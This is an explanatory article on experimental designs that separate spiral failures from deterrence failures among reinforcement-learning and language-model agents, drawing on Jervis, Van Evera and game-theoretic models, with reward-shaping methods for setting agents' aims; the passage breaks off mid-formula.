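# Experiments that separate spiral failures from deterrence failures among learning agents

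## Two opposite misreadings that can lead to the same conflict

Spiral failures and deterrence failures are two kinds of conflict that begin with a misreading. In a spiral failure, an agent that mainly wants to keep what it has mistakes another's defensive move for a hostile one and responds in kind. In a deterrence failure, an agent that stands to gain from taking what others have mistakes another's restraint or concession for weakness and attacks. The ideas come from the study of war between states, but they apply to any parties that can arm, threaten, concede or seize while guessing at each other's aims, which can include computer programs that learn how to act.

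The distinction matters because the remedies are opposite. Reassurance that would calm a frightened neighbour can tempt an aggressive one to attack, and a show of strength that would deter an aggressive neighbour can scare a frightened one into arming.

The political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two accounts in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Explainers such as Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) usually illustrate the spiral with the naval race between Germany and Britain before 1914, and failed deterrence with the Munich agreement of 1938. But Jervis warned in *War and Misperception* (1988) that the models only approximate the wars that inspired them.

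### What each side wrongly expects

MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera condensed Jervis's chapter into a short OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In both models, a state adopts a policy expecting it to improve the other side's behaviour, but the policy makes that behaviour worse.

In the spiral model, one side threatens or punishes the other, which becomes angry or frightened and widens its aims or grows more willing to fight for them. The first side concludes that its punishment was too mild and applies more. Two sides with only minor differences can escalate to war this way. Van Evera recommends conciliation as safer than punishment.

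In the deterrence model, one side appeases the other, conceding something in the hope of satisfying it. The other side believes that its threats produced the concession, expects more threats to produce more concessions, and makes new demands. When the appeaser finally draws a line, the other side dismisses the warning and crosses it. Van Evera recommends firmness instead of appeasement, and he counts two errors in this model against one in the spiral. The appeaser misjudges the effect of the concession, and the appeased state later misjudges whether the appeaser's threats are real.

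Jervis starts from the receiver's mistaken view of the sender, whereas Van Evera starts from the sender's mistaken forecast. For Jervis, the danger in a spiral is that each side wrongly sees the other as a menace to its vital interests, and the danger in the deterrence model is that an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight. His version is more useful to experimenters because it points to two beliefs they can try to measure. The first is attributed hostility, which is how strongly an agent believes that another intends to harm or exploit it, whether or not that is true. The second is perceived resolve, which is how likely an agent thinks another is to resist if attacked.

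Van Evera's handout offers a psychological explanation for why a peaceful state may not notice that it is frightening its neighbour. States underestimate the aggressiveness of their own conduct, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. Jervis gives the example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, in 1950. As American troops moved toward the Yalu River, on China's border, Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

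Some escalation involves no mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes a state that knows its arms threaten others and will probably provoke them, but arms anyway because it sees no other way to be safe. He calls this a security dilemma conflict and reserves the term "spiral model" for self-feeding conflicts fueled by misperception. He also acknowledges that the two models overlap. A state that holds its rival in contempt, sometimes because of earlier appeasement, may bully it and expect no resistance. The escalation that follows began with a belief that the rival was weak. So escalation alone does not identify a spiral failure.

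### When each policy works

The handout distinguishes four situations by whether each policy makes the other side behave better or worse. In one, either policy works, and in another, neither does.

| | Firmness improves behaviour | Firmness worsens behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Conciliation improves behaviour** | Either policy works | Only conciliation works |
| **Conciliation worsens behaviour** | Only firmness works | Neither policy works |

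The spiral model describes the top right cell and the deterrence model the bottom left. In the other two cells, the choice of policy cannot save or ruin the relationship, and observing the result would not help distinguish between the models. Van Evera thinks the mixed cells are common.

Which cell a pair of states falls into depends mostly on what the other side wants. Jervis even wrote that the heated argument between supporters of the two models is more about states' intentions than about rival theories. Van Evera reasons that an aggressor usually knows it is one, assumes that the other side knows it too, and therefore infers weakness from any concession. A state that is content with the status quo is likely to accept the concession.

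The effect of a concession also depends on things other than the other side's aims. Van Evera adds that giving in to an illegitimate claim signals a wider weakness than giving in to a legitimate one. Strong states are more likely than weak ones to credit their own threats for a concession. Some resources also make whoever receives them more powerful, so the other side can take what it could not take before. And some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors, in which case appeasement may be safer than the simple rule suggests. An experiment meant to isolate the effect of aims has to hold these other factors constant.

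Historians cannot do this, and they often cannot even establish the aims. Jervis thought that states' intentions may be impossible to determine even afterward, with all the relevant records open. An experimenter working with artificial agents can set the agents' aims. In the basic design one agent, the *defender*, never attacks first, and the experimenter sets or observes its *posture*, which is either firm (it arms, warns and retaliates) or conciliatory (it disarms, concedes and forgives). The experimenter also chooses the aims of the other agent, the *opponent*. A *security-seeking* opponent wants above all to keep what it has and gains little from taking what others have. A *greedy* opponent gains from taking even when it is not under threat.

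### Two games, one difference

Game theory gives these two sets of aims a precise form. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so in a single round two sensible players both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the players as having both offensive and defensive incentives to defect. If the game repeats indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible because defecting in one round can lead to worse outcomes in later rounds.

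In the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which is worth less. Each hunter would most like to trap the stag together, then to chase a rabbit while the others wait, then for everyone to chase rabbits, and least of all to wait alone. Nobody wants to cheat a reliable partner, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. That other hunter might misunderstand the situation, be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or doubt a third member of the group. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse because it gives the others a reason to leave first.

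The two rankings of the four outcomes differ only in the order of the top two. A security-seeking agent prefers peace to a successful attack, as in the stag hunt, while a greedy agent prefers the successful attack, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both rank mutual conflict third.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

An agent can be wrong or unsure about several things that people don't distinguish in everyday language. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) separate them in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, using examples from ancient Greece.

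- **Mistrust** is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Sparta does not know whether the leaders of Athens really want to dominate the Peloponnese.
- **Misperception** is imperfect observation of an adversary's actions. A low-level Athenian commander does something more aggressive than Athens' leaders wanted, and Sparta takes it for Athenian policy.
- **Misunderstanding** is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how far it currently trusts you. Athens builds ships, regards this as an affirmation of the status quo and believes that Sparta sees it the same way, while Sparta sees an aggressive move.

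These senses are narrower than Jervis's. He used "misperception" for any wrong inference, including misjudged intentions, and the economists would call much of what he described mistrust.

Mistrust is enough to produce a conflict that neither side wants, and the arithmetic is short. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, give a "normal" player, whose preferences are those of the stag hunt, a payoff of 1 for mutual peace and 0 for mutual conflict. Attacking a peaceful partner pays *g*, which is less than 1, and staying peaceful under attack costs *l*. The other player may be a "bad" type that always attacks, and μ is the probability of that. If normal types stay peaceful, then:

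- staying peaceful is worth (1 − μ) − μ*l* on average;
- attacking is worth (1 − μ)*g*.

Peace is the better choice only while μ is at most (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*). With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the limit is one third. If being caught off guard hurts three times as much (*l* = 3), the limit falls to one seventh. Above the limit, even a player that would much rather have peace attacks. One mistrustful side is enough to cause a conflict. Suppose B knows that A is a normal type, but A's mistrust of B is above the limit. A attacks out of fear, and B, expecting the attack, has to fight too, even if B is also normal.

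Their deterrence game changes only the attacker, which now ranks outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma and gets *x*, which is more than 1, for attacking a defender that does not resist. The defender wants to match whatever the attacker does. If the defender sees every attack clearly, it will resist, and the attacker, knowing this, will not attack. But the attacker may attack if it doubts that the defender will resist. If it puts the chance of resistance at *q* and expects peace when it holds back, attacking is worth (1 − *q*)*x* and holding back is worth 1, so it does better by attacking whenever *q* is below 1 − 1/*x*. For *x* = 2, that means any chance of resistance below one half.

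Conflict comes from overestimating the other side's hostility in the first game and from underestimating its resolve in the second. In both games, each side receives 0 when both fight.

### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward in the long run more likely. The agent also has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, and this *exploration* can make its behaviour close to random early in training. Experimenters give the agent its aims through the reward. An agent rewarded only for food grown in its own field has little reason to raid, but one rewarded equally for stolen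 food may learn to steal. The agent holds no opinion in words about its neighbour, so its "misreading" is a policy that responds to a defensive wall much as it would to preparations for an attack. An agent can also learn such a policy for reasons unrelated to its neighbour's intentions. For example, one that suffers random strikes during training may learn to strike early at everyone.

A language-model agent is built differently, around a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A program describes the situation to the model in words, lists the available moves, carries out the move the model chooses and includes the result in the next description. In the simplest setup, the model does not change during the game, and its only memory of earlier rounds is the text the program keeps in its input. The experimenter can assign aims in plain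 English and ask the agent what it thinks the other side intends. However, habits from the model's training may override the assigned aims, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the move.

### One log, two explanations

Suppose two agents hold neighbouring fields. Early on, the defender gives up a disputed strip of land without a fight. Later it builds a watchtower. The opponent arms, then attacks, and the log shows both sides armed and fighting until the end of the run.

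One explanation for the attack is that the opponent only wanted to keep its field, mistook the watchtower for the start of an invasion and struck first. The other is that the opponent wanted more land all along, took the surrendered strip as proof that the defender would not fight, and would have attacked with or without a watchtower. Both explanations fit the log. Under the first, the defender should leave out the watchtower, and under the second, it should hold on to the strip.

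Reading the log more closely does not settle which misreading led to the conflict, even if the log shows a textbook escalation. The United States and Japan exchanged a growing series of threats and countermeasures through the 1930s, but Jervis thought this escalation mostly revealed goals that were already incompatible, and that the spiral model should not be used to explain it. A longer log may not help either. In one of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models, where each side remembers only the latest move, once a conflict has had enough chances to start by accident, it carries no information about the other side's type.

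In a passage from his 1976 book, quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Jervis told people debating policy to ask themselves what behaviour by the adversary they would accept as evidence against their own interpretation. For the two fields, no behaviour in that single run would count as such evidence. It has to come from other runs, in which the experimenter changes what the opponent wants and how the defender behaves, and checks whether firmness raises conflict with one kind of opponent and lowers it with the other.

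## Crossing the opponent's aims with the defender's posture

The smallest experiment that can separate the two failures gives the opponent either security-seeking or greedy aims and the defender either a firm or a conciliatory posture. The experimenter runs each of the four combinations many times and records how often the opponent attacks, to learn how the defender's posture affects the attack rate. In this basic design the defender never attacks first, so the opponent starts every conflict.

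People who argue about policy often apply one of the two models to every opponent. The table gives the expected outcome for each combination of aims and posture if firmness always provokes (the spiral model applied to everyone), if weakness always invites attack (the deterrence model applied to everyone), and if each model holds only for its own kind of opponent.

| Opponent and defender | Firmness always provokes | Weakness always invites attack | Each model holds for its own opponent |
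|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking opponent, conciliatory defender | Little conflict | Much conflict | Little conflict |
| Security-seeking opponent, firm defender | Much conflict | Little conflict | Much conflict |
| Greedy opponent, conciliatory defender | Little conflict | Much conflict | Much conflict |
| Greedy opponent, firm defender | Much conflict | Little conflict | Little conflict |

The last column shows the crossover, in which firmness raises conflict with the security-seeking opponent and lowers it with the greedy one. Simpler explanations have trouble accounting for this. If an armed defender takes up more room and gets into more collisions, it will have more fights with both types. If greedy agents are just more violent, they will attack more often under both postures. Neither explains why the same posture has opposite effects when the experimenter changes only the opponent's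 aims.

An experimenter who tests only security-seeking opponents will find that a firm posture leads to more wars, and may wrongly conclude that firmness is dangerous in general. One who mixes the two types of opponent without recording which is which may find no effect, because the extra wars with one type cancel out the wars avoided with the other.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language-model agents played a repeated security dilemma in which each chose between "attack" and "do nothing", and any attack ended the game. The treatments added a third agent, told the agents when the game would end, or let them exchange public messages. Going from two agents to three raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. The experiment did not vary the agents' aims or give any of them a fixed posture, so the attack rates alone do not show whether a third agent made the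 others more frightened or more tempted.

### Who chooses the posture

When the experimenter assigns the defender's posture, the run tests how the opponent interprets the defender. Assignment should be random and independent of the opponent's type, so that firm defenders do not face greedy opponents disproportionately often.

When the defender chooses its own posture, the runs test how it reads the opponent. That is worth studying too, but the runs no longer isolate the effect of the posture. A defender may turn firm because the opponent has started to arm, so war can follow firmness even if firmness didn't cause it.

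*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises between language models that chose their own moves, which makes its results hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed a restrained pattern, and its opponents escalated because they expected it not to respond aggressively. That looks like a deterrence failure, but threats also did poorly. Across 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath could be observed, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time, and crossing a nuclear threshold typically brought counter-escalation. Both postures may have been bad, or the models that threatened may already have been in worse crises than those that held back. To tell which, an experimenter would have to assign the models' postures instead of letting them choose.

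The two kinds of run work best in sequence. The experimenter first assigns the defender's posture to find out which one keeps the peace with each type of opponent. The experimenter can then let the defender choose, and count how often it picks a posture that the earlier runs showed to be wrong for its opponent.

Van Evera's account of spirals separates two mistakes that can lead a defender to the wrong choice. The defender may misjudge what the other side cares about, as the United States did when its troops approached the Yalu. Or it may wrongly believe that threats generally make others give way, a belief Van Evera attributes to Kaiser Wilhelm II, among others. Telling the defender the opponent's true type helps to separate these mistakes. If the defender then stops threatening security-seeking opponents, it had misjudged their aims. If it continues, it probably misunderstands how such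 opponents respond to threats.

### A worked example

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. It shows what the opponent must believe and want for the crossover to appear.

The opponent thinks that the defender will strike first with probability *a*, a measure of attributed hostility, and that it will resist an attack with probability *r*, a measure of perceived resolve. If the opponent restrains itself, it gets 1 when the defender leaves it in peace and loses *l* when the defender strikes. If it attacks, it gains *g* when the defender gives way and loses *k* when the defender resists. On average:

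- restraint pays (1 − *a*) − *al*, which simplifies to 1 − *a*(1 + *l*);
- attack pays (1 − *r*)*g* − *rk*.

Both types lose *k* = 0.5 in a resisted attack. The security-seeking type has *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 4, so a successful attack is worth half as much to it as peace, and it loses heavily from a surprise attack. The greedy type has *g* = 1.5 and *l* = 0.5, so it prefers a successful attack to peace and loses little from a surprise attack.

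Suppose that both types of opponent believe that *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1 when the defender's posture is conciliatory, and that *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.6 when it is firm. The firm defender then looks both more dangerous and harder to rob.

| Opponent | Defender's posture | Restraint pays | Attack pays | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | Conciliatory | 0.75 | 0.40 | Restraint |
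| Security-seeking | Firm | −0.50 | −0.10 | Attack |
| Greedy | Conciliatory | 0.925 | 1.30 | Attack |
| Greedy | Firm | 0.55 | 0.30 | Restraint |

The security-seeking opponent attacks the firm defender because it expects to lose whatever it does, but to lose less by attacking. The greedy opponent attacks the conciliatory defender because it expects to win.

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) calls these two motives the predatory and preemptive incentives. The predatory incentive is what a player gains by attacking a peaceful opponent instead of staying at peace. The preemptive incentive is what it gains by attacking an aggressive opponent instead of waiting to be attacked. In the example, the predatory incentive is *g* − 1, or −0.5 for the security-seeking type and 0.5 for the greedy one. The preemptive incentive is *l* − *k*, or 3.5 for the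 security-seeking type and 0 for the greedy one. Each type therefore has only one of the two reasons to attack, so the example separates them cleanly.

Now suppose that, whichever posture it shows, the defender never strikes first and resists seven attacks out of ten. If the opponent knows this, then *a* = 0 and *r* = 0.7. Restraint yields 1 for either type, while attack yields −0.20 for the security-seeking type and 0.10 for the greedy type. Neither type attacks, so both conflicts in the table came from wrong beliefs about the defender.

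This design works only if the defender's actual conduct stays the same across postures. If the experimenter programs the conciliatory defender to give way nine times out of ten, the defender really is weak, and the greedy opponent's attack is a sound decision rather than a misreading. With these payoffs, and with no danger of being struck first, the greedy type does better by attacking whenever the true chance of resistance is below 0.25.

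### The same game with one belief or two

The example closely resembles the one-shot security dilemma in Acemoglu and Wolitzky, where μ is the probability that the other player is a bad type that always attacks. When *r* = *a* and *k* = 0, the comparison of restraint and attack is exactly theirs, with *a* in place of μ.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, a single number represents both how likely a player is to strike first and how likely it is to fight back if attacked, so a player cannot look resolute without looking hostile. More importantly, nothing deters a greedy player, because when *g* is above 1, attacking has a higher payoff than restraint at every value of μ. They assume that bad types always attack. Their deterrence game is the opposite special case, where *a* = 0 and *k* = 0 and the opponent attacks when (1 − *r*)*g* is greater than 1. The worked example keeps *a* and *r* separate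 because a two-by-two design needs both an opponent that can be frightened and one that can be deterred, facing the same defender.

Firmness also has to change both beliefs. If it raised only *r*, to 0.6, and left *a* at 0.05, neither type would attack the firm defender, and the spiral failure would disappear. If it raised only *a*, both types would attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel describe the same tension with weapons, which make a surprise attack less profitable for the attacker but also worse for the victim. The first effect weakens the predatory motive, and the second can strengthen the preemptive one. In their model, very destructive weapons typically deter, while weapons of intermediate destructiveness may make peace less stable.

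With everything else fixed, the crossover appears only when the cost of fighting, *k*, is between about 0.08 and 1.17. At *k* = 0, the greedy opponent would attack even the firm defender, because attacking would pay 0.60 and restraint 0.55. At *k* = 3, the security-seeking opponent would stop attacking the firm defender, because attacking would pay −1.60 and restraint −0.50.

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found a similar dependence in a much richer game, in which two players decide whether to challenge each other's hold on a disputed territory. Economists call actions strategic complements when one player's aggression makes aggression more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes when it makes aggression less attractive. Fear of the other player therefore encourages attacks under complements and discourages them under substitutes. In this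 game the actions are complements if the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large, and substitutes otherwise. An experimenter who sets a very large penalty for fighting may therefore turn both types of opponent into agents that firmness deters, so it helps to compute the four cells before running anything.

### Why a difference in greed is not enough

Varying only the gain from a successful attack, the obvious way to build two types of opponent, cannot produce a crossover if both types draw the same beliefs from the same posture and always take the action with the higher expected payoff.

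To see why, subtract the payoff of restraint from the payoff of attack:

(1 − *r*)*g* − *rk* − 1 + *a*(1 + *l*)

The opponent attacks when this is above zero, and raising *g* can only make it larger. So at any given pair of beliefs, if attacking is worthwhile for the type with the smaller *g*, it is also worthwhile for the type with the larger *g*. The crossover therefore cannot happen, because it would require the security-seeking opponent to attack the firm defender and the greedy opponent to leave the same defender alone.

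In the example, if both types have *l* = 4, the greedy one attacks under both postures, and posture changes only the security-seeking one's behaviour. If both have *l* = 0.5, the security-seeking one never attacks, and posture changes only the greedy one's behaviour. Each experiment yields only half of the pattern and would seem to support one model over the other.

In the literature on reassurance, the same ordering is an advantage. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that benign and hostile states lose equally when someone exploits their cooperation, but only hostile states gain by exploiting others. Benign states are therefore always more willing to cooperate, so a cooperative move can reveal good intentions. Yoder and Haynes tested this in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) with 321 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. In the second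 round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation and $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, while a hostile player earned $0.67 for mutual cooperation and $1 for defecting against a cooperator. Both types earned $0.33 if both players defected and nothing if they cooperated with a defector.

The signal worked roughly as Kydd expected. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. These payoffs suit a study of whether benign players can recognise each other, but not a crossover experiment, because the hostile type has at least as much reason to defect as the benign type at every level of trust.

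This problem has two solutions. One is to let the types differ in how much they fear being attacked as well as in how much they want to attack, as the worked example does with *l*. The other is to let the two types read the same posture differently. Suppose *l* stays at 4 for both, but the greedy opponent takes the firm defender's arms to be purely defensive, so that *a* stays at 0.05 while *r* rises to 0.6. The greedy opponent's payoff is then 0.75 for restraint and 0.30 for attack, so it holds back. The security-seeking opponent still attacks, and the crossover returns.

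This is plausible, because an aggressor that knows it is one can easily explain its neighbour's arms, whereas a peaceful state does not see why anyone would arm against it. But it means that two different mechanisms can produce the same crossover, and the experimenter has to measure each type's beliefs to know which one did.

Learning agents do not always take the better-paying action, which weakens the argument somewhat. Suppose both types have *l* = 2 and make more mistakes when the two payoffs are close. Moving from the conciliatory to the firm posture changes the advantage of attacking from −0.45 to −0.20 for the security-seeking type and from 0.45 to 0.20 for the greedy type. The security-seeking type will then attack more often and the greedy type less often, even though they differ only in *g* and neither changes its preferred action. The security-seeking type still cannot become the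 more frequent attacker. The worked example predicts that reversal against the firm defender, so looking for it is a more demanding test than looking for attack rates that move in opposite directions.

### Adding a neutral posture

An experiment that compares only a firm and a conciliatory defender can show that attack rates differ, but not which posture caused the difference. Security-seeking opponents might attack the firm defender more often because it frightened them, or because the conciliatory one reassured opponents that would otherwise have attacked. Experimenters can separate these explanations by comparing both postures with a neutral defender that keeps its initial arms, issues no warnings and makes no concessions.

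The neutral defender may not be safe. If it leads the opponent to believe that *a* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.4, neither type in the worked example attacks. If it leads to beliefs exactly halfway between the two postures, *a* = 0.175 and *r* = 0.35, both types attack, one out of fear and the other because the defender looks weak. The two sets of beliefs are close enough that the experimenter could easily get either.

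The two postures may also differ in strength. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states find it systematically harder to reassure others than to convince them of their resolve. The most prominent ways of signalling good intentions leave even an honest sender more vulnerable, and a hostile sender often has good reason to imitate them. The analysis concerns states, but an experimenter might well find that the conciliatory defender barely differs from the neutral one while the firm defender differs a good deal.

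A design that crosses the opponent's aims with the defender's posture needs a manipulation check, a separate test that the posture changed what the opponent believed. Without one, a missing crossover could simply mean that the opponents paid no attention to the posture. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* shows that when actions are strategic complements, a hawkish third party can make conflict more likely by sending a public message that makes both players more aggressive. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a version of this on people in a laboratory, assigning them types through different payoff tables. In some treatments more players chose the aggressive option after a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests, among other possibilities, that players may have ignored the recommendations.

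### Correcting the opponent's beliefs

The correct-beliefs arm changes only one thing: the opponent learns that the defender never strikes first and resists seven times out of ten. A language-model agent can receive this in its instructions. A reinforcement-learning agent could practise against the defender until its predictions match the defender's conduct. If the conflicts came from misreadings, they should go away.

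It is better still to correct the opponent's beliefs one at a time, because this shows which mistake caused each conflict, and the four basic cells cannot. In the worked example, the security-seeking opponent stops attacking the firm defender if told only that the defender will not strike first (*a* = 0). It still attacks if told only the true chance of resistance, since its expected payoff is −0.50 for restraint and −0.20 for attack. The greedy opponent stops attacking the conciliatory defender if told only the true chance of resistance. Telling it only that the defender is harmless makes no difference, because it already thought a first strike unlikely.

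An opponent whose gain from a successful attack is above 4.5 attacks the defender even when it knows the true chance of resistance. It expects to lose most of its fights but thinks the occasional victory is worth it. Such an opponent is greedy, and deterrence has not worked, but the conflict is not a deterrence failure in the sense used here because the opponent has misread nothing. Correct beliefs are also unlikely to end what Van Evera calls a security dilemma conflict, in which a state's arms really do endanger its neighbour and both know it.

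The arm also becomes harder to interpret if the defender is an adaptive agent that might attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that when two players know exactly how much peace is worth, and know that the other knows, peace is sustainable as long as neither has a predatory incentive. If each has its own very accurate but slightly uncertain estimate, the preemptive incentive counts too, and for identical players the sum of the two incentives must be below zero. Two security-seeking agents with the payoffs of the worked example have a predatory incentive of −0.5 and a preemptive incentive of 3.5. They meet the first condition but not the second, because the sum is 3. Both would prefer peace, but the small chance that the other sees things differently would be enough to make them fight. The basic design avoids this by using a defender that never attacks first.

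### A defender that deserves suspicion

In the cases so far, every opponent that feared the defender was mistaken, because no defender was dangerous. An experiment limited to such defenders cannot distinguish an agent that judges well from one that never attacks, because both can score perfectly wherever peace is the right choice. Adding a greedy defender, which strikes first when it sees an opportunity, gives the opponent a real reason to be afraid.

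If a defender is greedy and resists seven attacks out of ten, a security-seeking opponent with accurate beliefs should attack it when the defender's chance of striking first is above 0.24. In the log, these attacks look just like spiral failures, since a security-seeking agent is attacking an armed neighbour, but they should persist in the correct-beliefs arm. If they disappear there, something is wrong with how the experimenter conveys the truth to the agents.

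The greedy defenders also change what a firm posture means to anyone who has met them, and a formula from Acemoglu and Wolitzky shows by how much. In the version of their game where one side moves first, the second side mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one with probability π. If the second side initially believes the first is bad with probability μ, then after seeing what looks like a hostile move it should raise that probability to μ / (μ + (1 − μ)π). The same formula applies to arming. If 5% of defenders are greedy and all of them arm, while one in eight harmless defenders also arms, then about 30% of armed defenders are greedy.

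That is the value of *a* that the firm posture induced in the worked example. A security-seeking opponent that learned in such a population would be right to attack armed defenders, given what it can see, but about seven in ten of the defenders it attacked would be harmless. Those conflicts are spiral failures, even though the opponent reasoned well. The experimenter therefore needs to fix the share of greedy defenders that an opponent meets during training in advance and keep it the same for both types.

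## Building opponents whose aims are known

In the worked example, the security-seeking opponent differed from the greedy one mainly in *g*, the gain from a successful attack, and *l*, the loss from a surprise attack. An experimenter can't set these values directly in a learning agent, because its behavior results from its reward, its environment and the agents it meets in training.

Experimenters can write an opponent's behaviour as rules, change its reward for each outcome, or add a term to its reward that depends on how other agents are doing. Researchers often add such a term to encourage learning agents to cooperate. Two of the standard terms don't work as settings for greed and fear, despite resembling them, though one of the two, envy, comes surprisingly close.

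### Scripts and payoff changes

A scripted opponent follows a fixed rule, such as "attack whenever the defender disarms". Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained language models against scripted strategies in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*. Play against cooperative scripts determined the model's ordinary payoff, play against adversarial scripts such as "always defect" measured how easily others could exploit it, and play against collusive scripts measured harmful coordination. They put each strategy in only one of these groups, because using it in two gave the model conflicting training signals.

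Scripts give the experimenter complete control over conduct, but a script has no aims. A scripted agent that attacks armed neighbours will do so even when it has nothing to lose, and an experimenter who scripts both opponents has programmed the crossover in advance. Scripts suit the defender, whose true conduct has to stay the same across postures. They are also useful for testing the analysis, which should identify a spiral failure that the experimenter planted.

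Experimenters can change a learning agent's aims by changing its payoffs. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) state the usual two-player conditions for *greed* and *fear* in *Fairness over Equality*. A game contains greed if defecting against a cooperator yields a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, and fear if mutual defection yields a higher payoff than cooperating with a defector. The stag hunt has only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

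Off-the-shelf versions of these games may still be useless for a crossover. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a stag hunt that pays 4 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector and 2 for defecting, whatever the other player does. Its prisoner's dilemma pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If mutual cooperation is rescaled to 1 and mutual defection to 0, the stag hunt has *g* = 0 and *l* = 1, and the prisoner's dilemma has *g* = 2 and *l* = 0.5. The two games differ in the right direction, but under the beliefs in the worked example the stag hunt player never attacks and the prisoner's dilemma player always does, so changing the defender's posture would not affect either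 player's choice.

Changing agents' payoffs can also fail to change their behavior as intended. Many studies use two grid-world games. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back where agents strip a patch bare, and agents can fire a beam at each other. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, doubled the value of an apple from 1 to 2 for two of the five agents in Clean Up, but those two ate about as many apples as the others. Demir and colleagues halved the value of an apple for some agents in Harvest, and those agents became more aggressive with the beam than the others, although their payoff from fighting was unchanged.

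### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward. Let *R* be what the agent earns from the game and *M* the mean of what the other agents earn. Together they form an angle:

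θ = arctan(*M* / *R*)

When neither number is negative, 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° that it gets as much as the average of the others, and 90° that the others get everything. The experimenter chooses a target angle φ and a weight *w*, which sets how much the target matters. The agent then learns from

*U* = *R* − *w* × |φ − θ|

Suppose an agent earns 3, the other earns 1, and the target is 45°. The observed angle is 18.4°, so the gap is 26.6°, or 0.464 radians. With *w* = 0.2 and the gap in radians, the penalty is 0.093 and *U* is 2.91. An equal split of 2 each carries no penalty, so its *U* is 2 in either unit, and the agent prefers the unequal split. With the gap in degrees, the penalty is 5.3 and *U* is −2.3, so the agent prefers the equal split. A published weight therefore has to be used with its original angle unit.

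McKee and colleagues smoothed the rewards over recent steps and trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. When all 30 had the same target, altruists (90°) earned the most in total. In a version of Harvest, they earned 1,553, against 588 for selfish agents (0°), but a few of the altruists collected most of that reward. In Clean Up, mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned 1,939, against 564 for populations made up entirely of altruists.

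Equal increases in the angle can have very different effects on the group's return. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented this reward for nine games. In Clean Up, the group's return was 0.02 at 0°, 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°. In an open version of Harvest, it fell from 80 at 0° to 68 at 45°, then rose to 238 at 67.5°.

Both studies used only angles between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic), and the formula becomes ambiguous below 0°. Demir and colleagues point out that the angle is negative both when an agent gains while the others lose and when it loses while they gain. A reward of 2 for the agent and −1 for the others gives an angle of about −27°, and so does −2 for the agent and 1 for the others, although the first agent ends up ahead and the second has sacrificed its own reward.

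McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum, which removes the ambiguity:

*U* = *R* cos φ + *M* sin φ

With the earlier rewards of 3 and 1, a target of 45° gives 2.83 and a target of −15° gives 2.64. At −15°, an agent gains 0.26 for every point the other agent loses. Madhushani and colleagues used this version to train agents at −15°.

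### Inequity aversion

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike both having less than others and having more. They call these feelings, loosely, envy and guilt. Since agents in a running game earn at different moments, each one has a smoothed reward *E*, which the program updates at every step:

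new *E* = γλ × old *E* + *R*

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and λ is a setting that controls how fast past earnings fade. With *N* agents, agent *i* learns from

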